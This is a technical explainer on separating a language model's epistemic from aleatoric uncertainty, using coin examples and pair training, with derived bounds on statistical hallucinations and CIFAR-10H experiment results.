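# Using a Model's Own Conditional Predictions to Estimate What It Does Not Know

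## Why one probability cannot show what a model does not know

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, so when the text is a question, it assigns one to every possible answer. An answer can get a probability of 0.3 for two different reasons. The model may lack the knowledge that would settle the question, or the question may have several right answers, and this one may turn up about 30% of the time. Users often treat the probability as a measure of trust, so that 0.95 looks safe and 0.3 does not, but the number alone does not show which reason applies.

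Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that tries to distinguish such cases. One family of methods shows the model an answer, often one it has just produced, and measures how much its next prediction changes. If the model already has the right probabilities, another sample answer adds no information, so the prediction should not change. A large change suggests that the model was missing information.

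### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty is *aleatoric* when it comes from randomness in the answers themselves and *epistemic* when it comes from lack of knowledge. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, trace the words to the Latin *alea*, a roll of the dice, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give a standard illustration. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give a 50% probability both to a coin landing heads and to the Swahili word "kichwa" meaning "head" rather than "tail". A dictionary would remove the doubt about the word, but no reference work would help with the coin.

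A language model may spread its probability over several answers because it doesn't know the right one or because several are right. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two medical questions. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one answer, insulin. "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several, including metformin and sulfonylureas, and some are more common than others. A model that spreads its probability over three hormones doesn't know the answer, but the same spread over three medications may be exactly right. Even factual questions have some aleatoric uncertainty when the answer is free text, because people phrase things differently. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of asking a model to "tell me about" digit 5641 of π. The reply "That is 7" may get a low probability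 because the model has no idea what the digit is, or because another reply, such as "Sure, it's an odd number", was also plausible.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are both defined relative to the *true distribution* q(y|x), the probability that the process the model imitates gives answer y to question x. The model's own probability, p(y|x), is its *marginal prediction*, which it makes from the question alone. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in q, and epistemic uncertainty is the gap between p and q.

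The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than these definitions suggest. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, which would make uncertainty we had called aleatoric epistemic. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers use the two words for several distinct quantities. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out that definitions conflict when a model is too simple to represent the true distribution. Some count the resulting error as aleatoric, because more data will not remove it, while others count it as epistemic. The convention here is that of Tomov and colleagues, who count any gap between p and q as epistemic.

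Epistemic uncertainty is often defined as the reducible part, meaning the part that more data would remove, but that data has to include information other than more of the same training data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small counterexample to the usual definition. All the training data concern one question, whose answers are fair coin flips. The model is then asked a different question, whose answer is a hidden bit unrelated to those flips. No amount of the same training data would help, but a single answer to the new question would remove the uncertainty. The broader definition suits the methods discussed here, because they show the model an answer to the same question it is asked.

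### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(q) = −Σ q(y) log q(y)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and an answer that is certain has none. The gap between two distributions has its own measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)]

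Epistemic uncertainty, KL(q‖p), is zero only when p and q agree. Tomov and colleagues add it to aleatoric uncertainty, H(q). The sum equals the average value of the usual training loss, −Σ q(y) log p(y).

H(q) is rarely known for real data, so we usually cannot subtract it from the measured loss to find how much of the loss comes from what the model does not know. As Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbabilityBench*, each input usually has only one observed label, which is not enough to determine the probabilities behind it. A perfect model of a fair coin has a loss of 1 bit, but so does a model that gives even odds to a coin with two heads. Dai and colleagues built simulated worlds in which they could compute q exactly, but nobody can do that for ordinary questions.

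The third quantity, *mutual information*, says how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A;B) = H(A) − average of H(A|B)

H(A|B) is the entropy left in A once B is known. Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when A and B are independent. In this report, A and B will mostly be two answers to the same question.

### What calibration leaves open

A model's probabilities are *calibrated* if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is valuable, and language models are well calibrated before developers tune them for conversation. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) found almost no miscalibration to correct in 45 published model checkpoints. Recalibrating them improved the loss by less than 0.34%.

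Yet calibration is a statement about averages. Johnson and colleagues make this explicit by defining it through groups of inputs that the model treats alike. A model is calibrated if

p(y|x) = average of q(y|x′) over all inputs x′ in the same group as x

This formula does not require the inputs in a group to resemble one another. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that ignores the context and always gives each word a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language. This model is fully calibrated but nearly useless. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical case, in which every answer gets a confidence of 0.8, 80% of the answers are correct, and the other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. The measured calibration error is zero, but anyone who noticed which questions involve converting between the two could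 predict every failure.

Statisticians call the loss from such lumping together the *grouping loss*. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show where it sits. For a calibrated model, the average entropy of its predictions splits exactly into two terms: the entropy of the answer given the full input, and the mutual information between answer and input given the prediction. The latter term is what the input could still have told about the answer and the prediction left out, and it is the model's epistemic uncertainty. Only the sum of the two is visible in the predictions. (Johnson and colleagues propose a stricter standard, second-order calibration, under which the model must also report how far the true probabilities vary within a group.)

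### The non-identifiability result

Tomov and colleagues turn this into an impossibility result. For any prediction p over the K ≥ 2 possible answers to a question, there is a possible true distribution q₁ with KL(q₁‖p) = 0 and another, q₂, with KL(q₂‖p) ≥ log K.

To prove this, let q₁ be p itself, which makes the divergence zero. Let q₂ put all its weight on the answer to which p gives the least probability, p_min. The sum in the divergence then has a single term, log(1/p_min). Since K probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all exceed 1/K, p_min is at most 1/K, and the divergence is at least log K.

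Any score computed from p alone, such as its entropy or its highest probability, has the same value whether the truth is q₁ or q₂, so it cannot distinguish a perfect model from a badly wrong one. High confidence does not rule out a large error. If p is 0.98 on one answer and 0.02 on the other, the divergence from q₂ is 5.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split.

Calibration narrows the range of possible epistemic uncertainty but does not determine its value. When a calibrated model gives one answer probability 0.98, the other answer is not usually certain, so q₂ is a contrived case. But inputs that receive the same prediction p from a calibrated model can still differ in their true distributions. If they all have the true distribution p, the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If each input instead has one fixed answer, and those answers occur across the group in the proportions p, all of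 the entropy H(p) is epistemic. Anything in between is also possible. When p is an even split over K answers, H(p) equals log K, so calibration does not shrink the gap between q₁ and q₂ at all.

Scores based on entropy have a good record, which Tomov and colleagues attribute to testing on questions with exactly one correct answer. For such questions, H(q) is zero and the epistemic uncertainty reduces to −log p(correct answer). A flat prediction gives no answer a high probability, so high entropy guarantees a large error. If the model's average loss is small, low entropy also implies a small error with high probability. Both results depend on there being a single correct answer. On questions with several correct answers, the same scores ranked the models' errors little better than chance.

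### Two coins

Suppose two models must each predict the next toss of a coin. The *fair-coin model* is told that its coin is fair. The *unknown-bias model* is told only that its coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and that the two cases are equally likely. Its probability for heads is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as the fair-coin model's.

Those two marginal predictions do not distinguish the models. Both have an entropy of 1 bit, and both are calibrated if the two types of biased coin are equally common. The fair-coin model has no epistemic uncertainty, but the KL divergence between the true distribution and the unknown-bias model's prediction is 0.53 bits, whichever way its coin is biased.

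Suppose each model is now shown one toss that came up heads. The fair-coin model's probability of heads on the next toss stays at 0.5. Heads is nine times as likely from the coin that favours heads as from the other, so the unknown-bias model's probability that it has the heads-favouring coin rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Its probability of heads on the next toss becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This is a *conditional prediction*, the probability of an answer given the question and an earlier answer, written p(y2|y1,x).

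The same difference appears in the joint predictions, the probabilities that each model gives to a pair of tosses:

| Two tosses | Fair-coin model | Unknown-bias model |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| heads, tails | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| tails, heads | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| tails, tails | 0.25 | 0.41 |

In both columns, the rows that begin with heads add up to 0.5, which is all that the marginal prediction contains. How each column divides that 0.5 among those rows shows what the model does not know. The tosses in the fair-coin column are independent, so their mutual information is zero, while in the other column it is 0.32 bits. That is less than the 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty because a single toss leaves some doubt about which coin it is. A test that shows the model only one answer will therefore tend to understate its ignorance.

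The point predates its use with language models. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two predictors that both give tails a probability of 1/3. The first assumes the coin has exactly that bias, while the second assumes it has either two heads or two tails. The first therefore gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, and the second gives it 1 in 3. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. Seeing one person's label should not change the network's forecast of the next person's label if people really disagree about the drawing, but it may remove the uncertainty if the network merely lacks data.

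Experimental evidence supports treating joint prediction as a separate skill. In *The Neural Testbed* (2021), by Osband, Wen and colleagues, seven ways of training small networks produced nearly identical errors on single predictions, between 0.122 and 0.130, but errors on joint predictions of ten labels ranged from 0.947 to 1.375. The ten labels belonged to different inputs, not to one repeated question, so this is evidence about joint prediction in general and only indirectly about the test described here.

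An ordinary image classifier outputs one distribution per image, and multiplying these outputs together treats the labels as independent. But a language model can take an earlier answer y1 as input along with the question x, so it gives p(y2|y1,x) directly. Multiplying this by p(y1|x) gives the joint prediction: p(y1,y2|x) = p(y1|x) × p(y2|y1,x).

However, the joint prediction is still only the model's output, and the impossibility proof applies to it too, even though the proof's statement is narrower. Suppose the unknown-bias model is given a fair coin. Its prediction of 0.5 was exactly right, yet it still moves to 0.82, which wrongly indicates ignorance. If the truth may be anything at all, no function of a model's outputs can rule out this error. If the model's predictions for *pairs* of answers are calibrated, the size of the change matches how far the true probabilities spread, on average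 over the inputs that the model treats alike, but it remains an estimate for any single question.

### The shown answer must count as a fresh draw

The step from 0.5 to 0.82 depends mainly on the assumption that the model treats the answer in its input as a fresh draw from the true process. In the example, that means a real toss of the same coin, made independently of the toss to come. Johnson and colleagues explain that two such answers are independent once the full input is fixed. A model's predictions treat them as dependent only when the model cannot distinguish which of several inputs it has, so dependence in the predictions can signal missing knowledge.

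*Self-conditioning* challenges this assumption. The model produces "heads", the tester adds that word to the input, and the model predicts again. No coin is flipped, so 0.82 is no better a forecast than 0.5 was, and anyone who adopted it would be mistaking the model's own guess for evidence. The 0.82 is what the model would predict if the process had really produced "heads". Comparing it with 0.5 therefore gives information only about the model.

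A language model receives the answer as text, and its response to that text may not reflect what it knows. Because passages often repeat themselves, a model may copy a word that has just appeared. Its predictions will then shift toward that word even when it knows the true distribution, and the test will wrongly indicate ignorance. In a list of medications, the probability of "metformin" falls once it has appeared, because lists rarely repeat an item, whatever the model knows about medicine. A model may also treat the inserted answer as a user's unreliable guess and disregard it, which would hide real ignorance. Tomov and colleagues doubt that models meet the assumption in practice, citing research on what happens when a prompt contradicts what a model has learned.

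### Four ways to carry out the test

Researchers have applied the idea in four main ways, which differ in what they require of the model and in how they try to make the assumption hold.

*Training on pairs* builds the assumption into the data. Johnson and colleagues collect two independent answers to each question, for instance from two human experts, and train the model to predict both, showing it the first answer when it predicts the second. The model learns from these examples how to interpret an earlier answer. This method requires a dataset with at least two answers per question and a round of training.

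Repeating the prompt with a candidate answer inside it requires no training. The tester tells the model that a certain answer is possible, asks the question again, and checks whether the prediction moves toward the candidate. If the model has firm knowledge, its prediction should stay the same even when the candidate is wrong. The result depends entirely on how an existing model interprets the inserted sentence.

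*Measuring the dependence between successive answers* uses the same kind of prompt but replaces the single comparison with an average. The tester samples answers, feeds each one back, combines the results into a joint prediction and computes its mutual information. For the two coins, this would give 0 and 0.32 bits.

*Generating a long run of answers*, each conditioned on all those before it, reveals the most about what a model does not know. Statisticians call this predictive resampling. Every run from the fair-coin model settles at about 50% heads. Half the runs from the unknown-bias model settle near 90% heads and half near 10%, so the final frequencies show both biases the model treats as possible and the probability it gives each. However, this method requires the model's predictions to stay consistent with one another over the whole run, while its only input is its own output.

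## Training a model to predict pairs of answers

Pair training teaches a model to treat an answer in its input as a fresh draw from the true process. Johnson and colleagues, who proposed the method, compare it to letting a student copy. Looking at someone else's paper can improve the guess of a student who doesn't know the answer, but it doesn't help an expert.

### The procedure

The method has three steps:

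1. For each question x, collect two answers, y1 and y2, independently from the true process.
2. Train the model to predict both answers by minimising the usual cross-entropy loss, which for a pair is −log p(y1|x) − log p(y2|y1,x).
3. When the trained model generates an answer y, compute two probabilities for it: p(y|x), from the question alone, and p(y|y,x), with y itself in the place of the first answer.

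Only the training data need paired answers. In step 3, the model uses its own answer in place of the expert's, which requires scoring the answer a second time. A language model needs almost no modification, since the trainer can join the question and the two answers into one text and train on it as usual. An image classifier with K labels needs a new output layer with K × K entries, one for each pair of labels. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* that a model with calibrated predictions for pairs also has calibrated predictions for each answer taken alone.

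Pairs of answers to the same question provide information that single answers can't, however many questions are asked. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads X-rays and predicts, for a large group of scans, a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which are which. With one label per scan, half the labels are yes and half are no in both cases. With labels from two independent doctors, the ambiguous scans produce all four combinations of yes and no equally often, while the clear scans produce only agreement.

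Most datasets have only one answer per question, and duplicating it to make a pair does not work. Foglia and colleagues prove that a model trained this way measures its total uncertainty and cannot separate what it does not know from randomness in the answers. For example, a model trained on duplicated tosses of a fair coin learns that the second toss always matches the first, so its probability of heads jumps from 0.5 to 1 after one head. This makes it appear to know nothing about the coin's bias, even though its initial prediction of 0.5 is exactly right. Annotators who confer would cause a milder version of the same error.

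The model's uncertainty also counts as epistemic or aleatoric depending on whether it concerns something the two answers share or something that varies independently between them. Johnson and colleagues define the question x as whatever information makes the two answers independent and identically distributed, even if the model never receives all of it. In one of their tasks, a model imitates experts crossing a frozen lake. The experts always know which patch of ice is unsafe, but the model's input includes its location only half the time. Both demonstrations in a pair have the same unsafe patch, so its location is part of the question, and uncertainty about it is epistemic. If each demonstration had its own unsafe patch, the same uncertainty would be aleatoric.

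Such pairs are easier to collect in some subjects than in others. Ahdritz and colleagues list crowdsourced labels as a natural source, along with training a small model to imitate a large one, since the large model can supply as many answers as the trainer wants. Foglia and colleagues add laboratory experiments, which researchers routinely repeat. But a patient's health outcome happens only once, so there is no second answer to collect.

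### Second-order calibration

An ordinary calibrated model predicts the average of q(y|x′) over the inputs x′ that it treats alike. We can apply the same definition to pairs by regarding (y1, y2) as one compound answer. Because the two answers are independent given the input, the true probability of the pair is q(y1|x) × q(y2|x). A model with calibrated pair predictions therefore satisfies

p(y1,y2|x) = average of q(y1|x′) q(y2|x′) over all inputs x′ in the same group as x

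An average of products generally differs from the product of the averages, and the difference is the covariance:

p(y1,y2|x) − p(y1|x) p(y2|x) = covariance of q(y1|x′) and q(y2|x′) within the group

The left side contains only the model's outputs, and the right side describes how the true probabilities vary among inputs that the model cannot distinguish. If they don't vary, every input in the group has the same true distribution p, and the marginal prediction is correct for each one.

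The unknown-bias model from the coin example gives two heads a probability of 0.41, compared with 0.25 if it treated the tosses as independent. The difference of 0.16 is the variance of the coin's probability of heads, which is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1.

Johnson and colleagues call a model *second-order calibrated* if it reports both a prediction and a table of covariances, and if, within each group, the prediction equals the mean of the true probabilities and the table equals their covariance. The argument above shows that calibrated pair predictions yield second-order calibration. The converse also holds, since adding p(y1|x) p(y2|x) back to the covariance recovers the pair prediction. This equivalence makes the method practical. Because q can't be observed, a model can't be trained directly to report how much q varies, but it can be trained on paired answers to predict pairs.

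Cross-entropy loss is lowest when a model predicts the true probabilities, but real models stop short of that minimum, so training on pairs may not produce calibrated predictions. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a model can still be nearly calibrated if no simple adjustment of its outputs would lower the loss by much. They consider this condition plausible for well-trained deep networks. For pair training, the condition has to hold for predictions about pairs, which far outnumber single answers, and this is especially demanding when the answers are whole sentences.

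*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) defines *epistemic calibration*, which differs from second-order calibration despite the similar name. It applies to models that predict a distribution over possible probabilities. Among inputs with the same predicted distribution, the observed frequency of the answer must equal that distribution's mean. Suppose the unknown-bias model is tested only on fair coins. It predicts that the probability of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1, with a mean of 0.5, and half the tosses come up heads, so it is epistemically calibrated. It is not second-order calibrated, because the true probability is the same for every coin. Testing Hoarau's criterion requires only one label per input, but for the same reason the test cannot establish that the predicted spread is real.

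### The epistemic variance and the confidence ratio

To judge a particular answer y, we need only the entry of the covariance table where both answers are y. Writing p(y,y|x) as p(y|x) × p(y|y,x) gives the *epistemic variance*:

V(y|x) = p(y,y|x) − p(y|x)²
= p(y|x) [p(y|y,x) − p(y|x)]

If the pair predictions are calibrated, V is the average squared gap between q(y|x′) and p(y|x) over the group. For the unknown-bias model, V = 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. This matches the squared gap, because the true probability is 0.4 away from the prediction whichever side the coin favors, and 0.4² = 0.16. For the fair-coin model, V is zero.

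One shown answer is enough to get this value exactly, because a squared gap involves only the average of q and the average of q², and pairs determine both. The mutual information between two tosses (0.32 bits) fell short of the epistemic uncertainty (0.53 bits) because the KL divergence contains a logarithm, which two answers do not determine.

V has a drawback when there are many possible answers. It can never exceed p(y|x), so a sentence with a probability of 0.002 has a tiny V even if the model has no idea whether it is true. Johnson and colleagues therefore define a second score, which they call the cheat-corrected epistemic confidence. We will call it the *confidence ratio*:

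C(y|x) = p(y|x) / p(y|y,x)

Once the input includes an answer, the model has the fact which that answer states but still can't predict the wording of the second answer. The denominator therefore reflects only the uncertainty about wording, and dividing by it cancels that uncertainty. Substituting the definition of V gives C = 1/(1 + V/p(y|x)²), so C is 1 when V is zero and falls towards 0 as V grows relative to p(y|x)². For the unknown-bias model, C = 0.5/0.82 = 0.61.

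Two scores Johnson and colleagues report for their model of the digits of π illustrate the cancellation. The model had learned digit 236, but it gave the correct reply "That is 8" a probability of only 0.019 because many other correct replies were possible. With that reply in the input, the probability was still 0.019, so C was 0.99. The model had not learned digit 2506. It gave "That's spelled S E V E N" a probability of 0.0022, which rose to 0.024 with the reply in the input, so C was 0.09.

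Foglia and colleagues extend the method to numerical answers, such as a wind tunnel measurement, by using the covariance of the two numbers instead of a table of all pairs, which would be infinite. By the same argument, this covariance equals the variance of the true *means* within the group. To estimate it, they draw answers from the model, feed each one back, multiply it by the new predicted mean, average these products and subtract the square of the original predicted mean. The covariance is a less complete measure than V. If two inputs have the same mean but different amounts of noise, a model that does not distinguish them will have a covariance of zero even though its prediction is wrong for both.

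### An interval for the true probability

V is an average squared error, and Chebyshev's inequality turns it into an interval. The inequality states that any random quantity lies k or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/k². Here the random quantity is the true probability q(y|x) for an input x drawn from the group. Its mean is p(y|x) and its standard deviation is √V, so for any β between 0 and 1,

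|q(y|x) − p(y|x)| < √(V/β) with probability at least 1 − β

With β = 0.05, the interval extends about 4.5 standard deviations on each side. For the unknown-bias model, that distance is √(0.16/0.05), or about 1.8, so the interval rules out nothing, since all probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Locating a true probability to within 0.1 at the same level would require V to be 0.0005 or less. The intervals are wide because Chebyshev's inequality assumes nothing about how the true probabilities are distributed within the group. A one-sided version, which bounds only how low the true probability might be, replaces √(V/β) with √(V(1/β − 1)), but at β = 0.05 this shortens the distance by less than 3%.

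### The chance that the true process would never give the answer

For an open question, we usually care more about whether an expert would ever say a particular sentence than about its exact probability. Johnson and colleagues call an answer with q(y|x) = 0 a *statistical hallucination*. The term covers false statements, unsafe actions and arithmetic errors, provided that the experts would never produce them.

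The confidence ratio limits how often this happens. Let Z be the true probability q(y|x′) for an input drawn at random from the group, and let 1{Z>0} be 1 when Z is positive and 0 otherwise. Multiplying Z by this indicator changes nothing, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(average of Z)² = (average of Z × 1{Z>0})² ≤ (average of Z²) × P(Z>0)

For a calibrated pair predictor, the average of Z is p(y|x), and the average of Z² is p(y,y|x) = p(y|x) p(y|y,x). Rearranging,

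P(Z>0) ≥ p(y|x)² / [p(y|x) p(y|y,x)] = C(y|x)

The chance that the true process would never give the answer is therefore at most 1 − C. (Johnson and colleagues derive the same bound from Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided relative of Chebyshev's.)

How close the bound is to the real chance depends on what the model does not know. For the unknown-bias model, 1 − C is 0.39, but the real chance is zero because both kinds of coin sometimes land heads. If the coin instead has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, then p(heads) is 0.5, one head raises it to 1, and 1 − C is 0.5, exactly the chance that heads is impossible. The bound is exact whenever the true probability takes only two values in the group, zero and some constant. Questions about π come close to this, because each wording has about the same probability for every digit it correctly describes. For the unlearned digit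 2506, "That's an even number" scored 0.53, and half of the ten digits are even. The claim that the digit's name has five letters scored 0.28, and three of the ten digits have five-letter names.

With most real questions, a model might know the facts but not whether the experts answer briefly or at length. That uncertainty also lowers C, so 1 − C will usually overstate the risk of a false answer.

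### Three decoding rules

A decoding rule is a procedure for choosing an answer from a model's probabilities. Johnson and colleagues give three that keep the rate of statistical hallucinations, among the questions the system answers, at or below a chosen limit β:

- *Selective filtering* generates one answer by any standard method and withholds it if 1 − C exceeds β.
- *Rejection sampling* keeps drawing answers from p(y|x) until it finds one for which 1 − C is below β.
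- *Top-1 search* considers only answers for which 1 − C is below β and returns the most probable of them, or no answer if none qualifies.

Suppose a model has reliably learned that doctors prescribe metformin for type 2 diabetes, but not whether they prescribe some rarer drug. If the model samples the rarer drug first, filtering gives no answer, while rejection sampling draws again and may return metformin. Top-1 search returns metformin if it is the most probable answer that qualifies. Rejection sampling preserves some of the variety in the experts' answers, but it needs a limit on attempts because some questions have no qualifying answer.

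The bound still holds after this selection because it holds separately for each group of inputs and each answer. A rule may therefore use the model's outputs in any way, including to sample at a changed temperature, search for high-probability sentences, or decline to answer. It may not use information about the input that the model's outputs don't reflect. If a system answers every input, its hallucination rate is at most 1 minus the average C of its answers.

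With β = 0.05, all three rules would reject both heads and tails for the unknown-bias model, since each has a C of 0.61. They would accept either answer for the fair-coin model, where C is 1. Rejecting both is strictly unnecessary, because both answers are possible for a biased coin. A low β therefore increases safety partly by rejecting acceptable answers.

### Guarantees over many inputs

The interval and the bound on hallucinations both apply to a random input from the group. For a particular question, the true probability is either in the interval or not, and the answer is either one an expert might give or not.

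If a model cannot tell apart 1,000 coins, of which 990 are fair and 10 have two heads, a calibrated pair predictor gives heads a probability of 0.505, with V = 0.0025. At β = 0.05, its interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.73. This contains the true probability for 99% of the coins, more than the promised 95%, but misses it for every two-headed coin, no matter how often we toss that coin. The answer "tails" has a C of 0.99, so all three decoding rules allow it. Allowing it is right for the group as a whole and stays well within the 5% limit, even though "tails" is impossible for the ten two-headed coins.

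The guarantee would fail completely for anyone who could recognise those ten coins and asked only about them. The same can happen by accident when users ask a different mix of questions from the one in the training data. Johnson and colleagues note that their model was overconfident on inputs outside the range of its training data, and suggest combining pair training with a separate method for such inputs.

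### Coherence checks

Every calibrated pair prediction is an average of products q(y1|x′) q(y2|x′), and such averages have properties that we can check without knowing q.

Swapping the two answers leaves each product of their probabilities unchanged, so the pair predictions must be symmetric, with p(y1,y2|x) equal to p(y2,y1|x). If a model gives "heads, tails" a different probability from "tails, heads", its predictions wrongly depend on the order of the answers.

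A calibrated model's table of pair probabilities also has no negative eigenvalues. This means that if we assign any number w(y) to each answer, multiply each entry of the table by w(y1) w(y2), and add up the results, the total can't be negative. This holds because the total is the average of a square, [Σ w(y) q(y|x′)]².

Finally, V is a variance and cannot be negative, so C cannot exceed 1. In other words, seeing an answer once must never make it less likely to occur again. This property is the easiest to check for a language model, because the check requires only the two scores that the method already uses, rather than a table of all pairs of sentences, which nobody could write out. The check also detects a model that treats the answers as items in a list, because such a model gives a repeat a lower probability, which pushes C above 1.

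But a model can pass every check and still be wrong. Suppose a model has learned that a coin is fair but tends to copy the previous answer, so its probability of heads rises to 0.7 after heads and its probability of tails rises to 0.7 after tails. Its table is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, and its C is 0.71. A model that was uncertain about the coin's bias could produce the same outputs.

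For small sets of answers, designers can build some of these properties into the model. When there are two possible answers, Johnson and colleagues have the network output only the probability μ of one of them and the correlation ρ between the two answers in a pair, both between 0 and 1. The epistemic variance is then ρμ(1 − μ). Since μ(1 − μ) is the total variance of a yes-or-no answer, ρ is the share of it that comes from ignorance, which is 0.64 for the unknown-bias model. When there are more possible answers, they make the output table symmetric and add a penalty for negative eigenvalues during training.

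For sentences, Johnson and colleagues could enforce neither property. Padding all answers to the same length did help, because otherwise the second answer starts at varying positions in the text and becomes harder to predict than the first, which adds noise to C. Some values of C were still above 1, most of them only slightly, but a few were enormous. The garbled reply "That's spelled E two" had a C of about 4,900, because the model gave it a low probability to begin with and a far lower one once it was in the input. They therefore recommend accepting an answer only if C is within β of 1, whether above or below, which for a calibrated model is the same rule as before.

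### Correcting an imperfect model with held-out pairs

The interval based on V assumes that the pair predictions are calibrated, and no real model's are perfectly so. For questions with two possible answers, coded 0 and 1, Johnson and colleagues remove the assumption by using a further set of paired answers that the model did not see in training. Let p be the model's probability of answer 1 and V its reported variance. For each held-out question, compute

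s = (y1 − p)(y2 − p) / max(V, ε)

where ε is a small positive number that prevents division by values near zero. Because y1 and y2 are independent given the question, the average of the numerator for that question is (q − p)², the true squared error. Squaring a single label's error would not work, since the average of (y − p)² is (q − p)² + q(1 − q), which mixes in the randomness of the answer itself.

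The average of s over the held-out set thus estimates how large the real squared errors are compared with the reported ones. Let γ be an upper confidence limit for that average. The corrected interval is

p ± √(γ × max(V, ε)/β)

and for a random new input it contains the true probability with probability at least 1 − β, unless the held-out sample was so unlucky that γ came out too low. The user sets the chance of that in advance. The proof requires nothing of p and V, so the correction also works for variance estimates from other methods.

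This deals with an error that cannot be detected from the model's outputs alone. When the unknown-bias model is applied only to fair coins, it wrongly gives V = 0.16. On held-out pairs, (y1 − 0.5)(y2 − 0.5) is +0.25 half the time and −0.25 the other half, so the average of s approaches zero and the intervals shrink. When the fair-coin model is applied to biased coins, it wrongly gives V = 0. The numerator then averages 0.16, so γ becomes large and the intervals widen.

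With one label per question, no such correction is possible. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied intervals for q that are valid whatever the true distribution, when no input occurs twice. She proved that any such interval must also contain the label, 0 or 1, with the same guaranteed probability. If every label is a fair coin flip, a 95% interval must have an average length of at least 0.95, however much data one collects. The result does not apply to paired answers, because each input occurs twice. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) makes the related point that repeated measurements allow a direct estimate of the variance of the responses at a given input.

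The method needs a large number of pairs, and how many depends on ε. A single s can be as large as 1/ε, so a small ε makes the average noisy. The simplest confidence limit, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds a margin of √(2 log(1/α)/(Nε²)) for N pairs, where log is the natural logarithm and α is the accepted chance of an unlucky sample. With a million pairs, ε = 0.0004 and α = 0.05, the margin is about 6. The average of s is at most 1 for a calibrated model, so γ could be near 7, which would make the intervals more than two and a half times as wide as they need to be. Johnson and colleagues got considerably tighter limits from a newer method based on betting strategies. Raising ε also reduces the margin, but if ε exceeds every reported V, all the intervals have the same width and the model's own estimate of its ignorance no longer affects them.

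The corrected guarantee is also weaker than the one for a calibrated model because it holds only on average over all inputs. It may fail on a subset chosen using the model's outputs, such as the questions on which the model is most confident. Johnson and colleagues suggest sorting the outputs into a fixed number of bins and running the correction separately in each. This restores the guarantee within each bin but requires enough held-out pairs in every bin.

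## Results of pair training, and training on more than two answers

The guarantees of pair training hold only if a model's pair predictions are calibrated, and theory alone can't show that a trained network makes such predictions. Johnson and colleagues therefore tested the method on three tasks where they either knew the true distribution or could estimate it from many labels.

### Ambiguous images

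CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as trucks, deer and airplanes. CIFAR-10H adds labels from at least 50 people for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, and the share of people who chose each label serves as the true distribution. Aleatoric uncertainty is almost zero for a clear picture of a truck but may be higher for a blurred animal, because annotators may disagree about what it shows.

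Johnson and colleagues first trained their networks on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images outside CIFAR-10H, with three labels each. They then continued training on half of CIFAR-10H, drawing two labels per image at random at every step, and kept the other half for testing. For the test, they sorted all combinations of image and label by the epistemic variance V, which is the squared error a model predicts for its own probabilities. They divided the combinations into 100 equal bins and measured the gap between the average V and the average actual squared error in each bin. The mean gap, multiplied by the number of classes, is the *second-order calibration error*.

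The table compares two pair-trained networks with two methods that do not use pairs. One pair-trained network was a ResNet, a common type of image classifier. The other was an SNGP network, a variant designed to keep dissimilar images distinct in its internal representation. The first method without pairs is an ensemble of eight separately trained ResNets, which uses the variance of their predictions to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The second is a single network, with all of its uncertainty treated as epistemic. Both methods were trained on the same two labels per image, but as separate examples.

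| Model | Predicted squared error | Actual squared error | Second-order calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Original task* | | | |
| Pair-trained ResNet | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 |
| Pair-trained SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 |
| Single network | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| *Harder task* | | | |
| Pair-trained ResNet | 0.134 | 0.154 | 0.022 |
| Pair-trained SNGP | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.011 |
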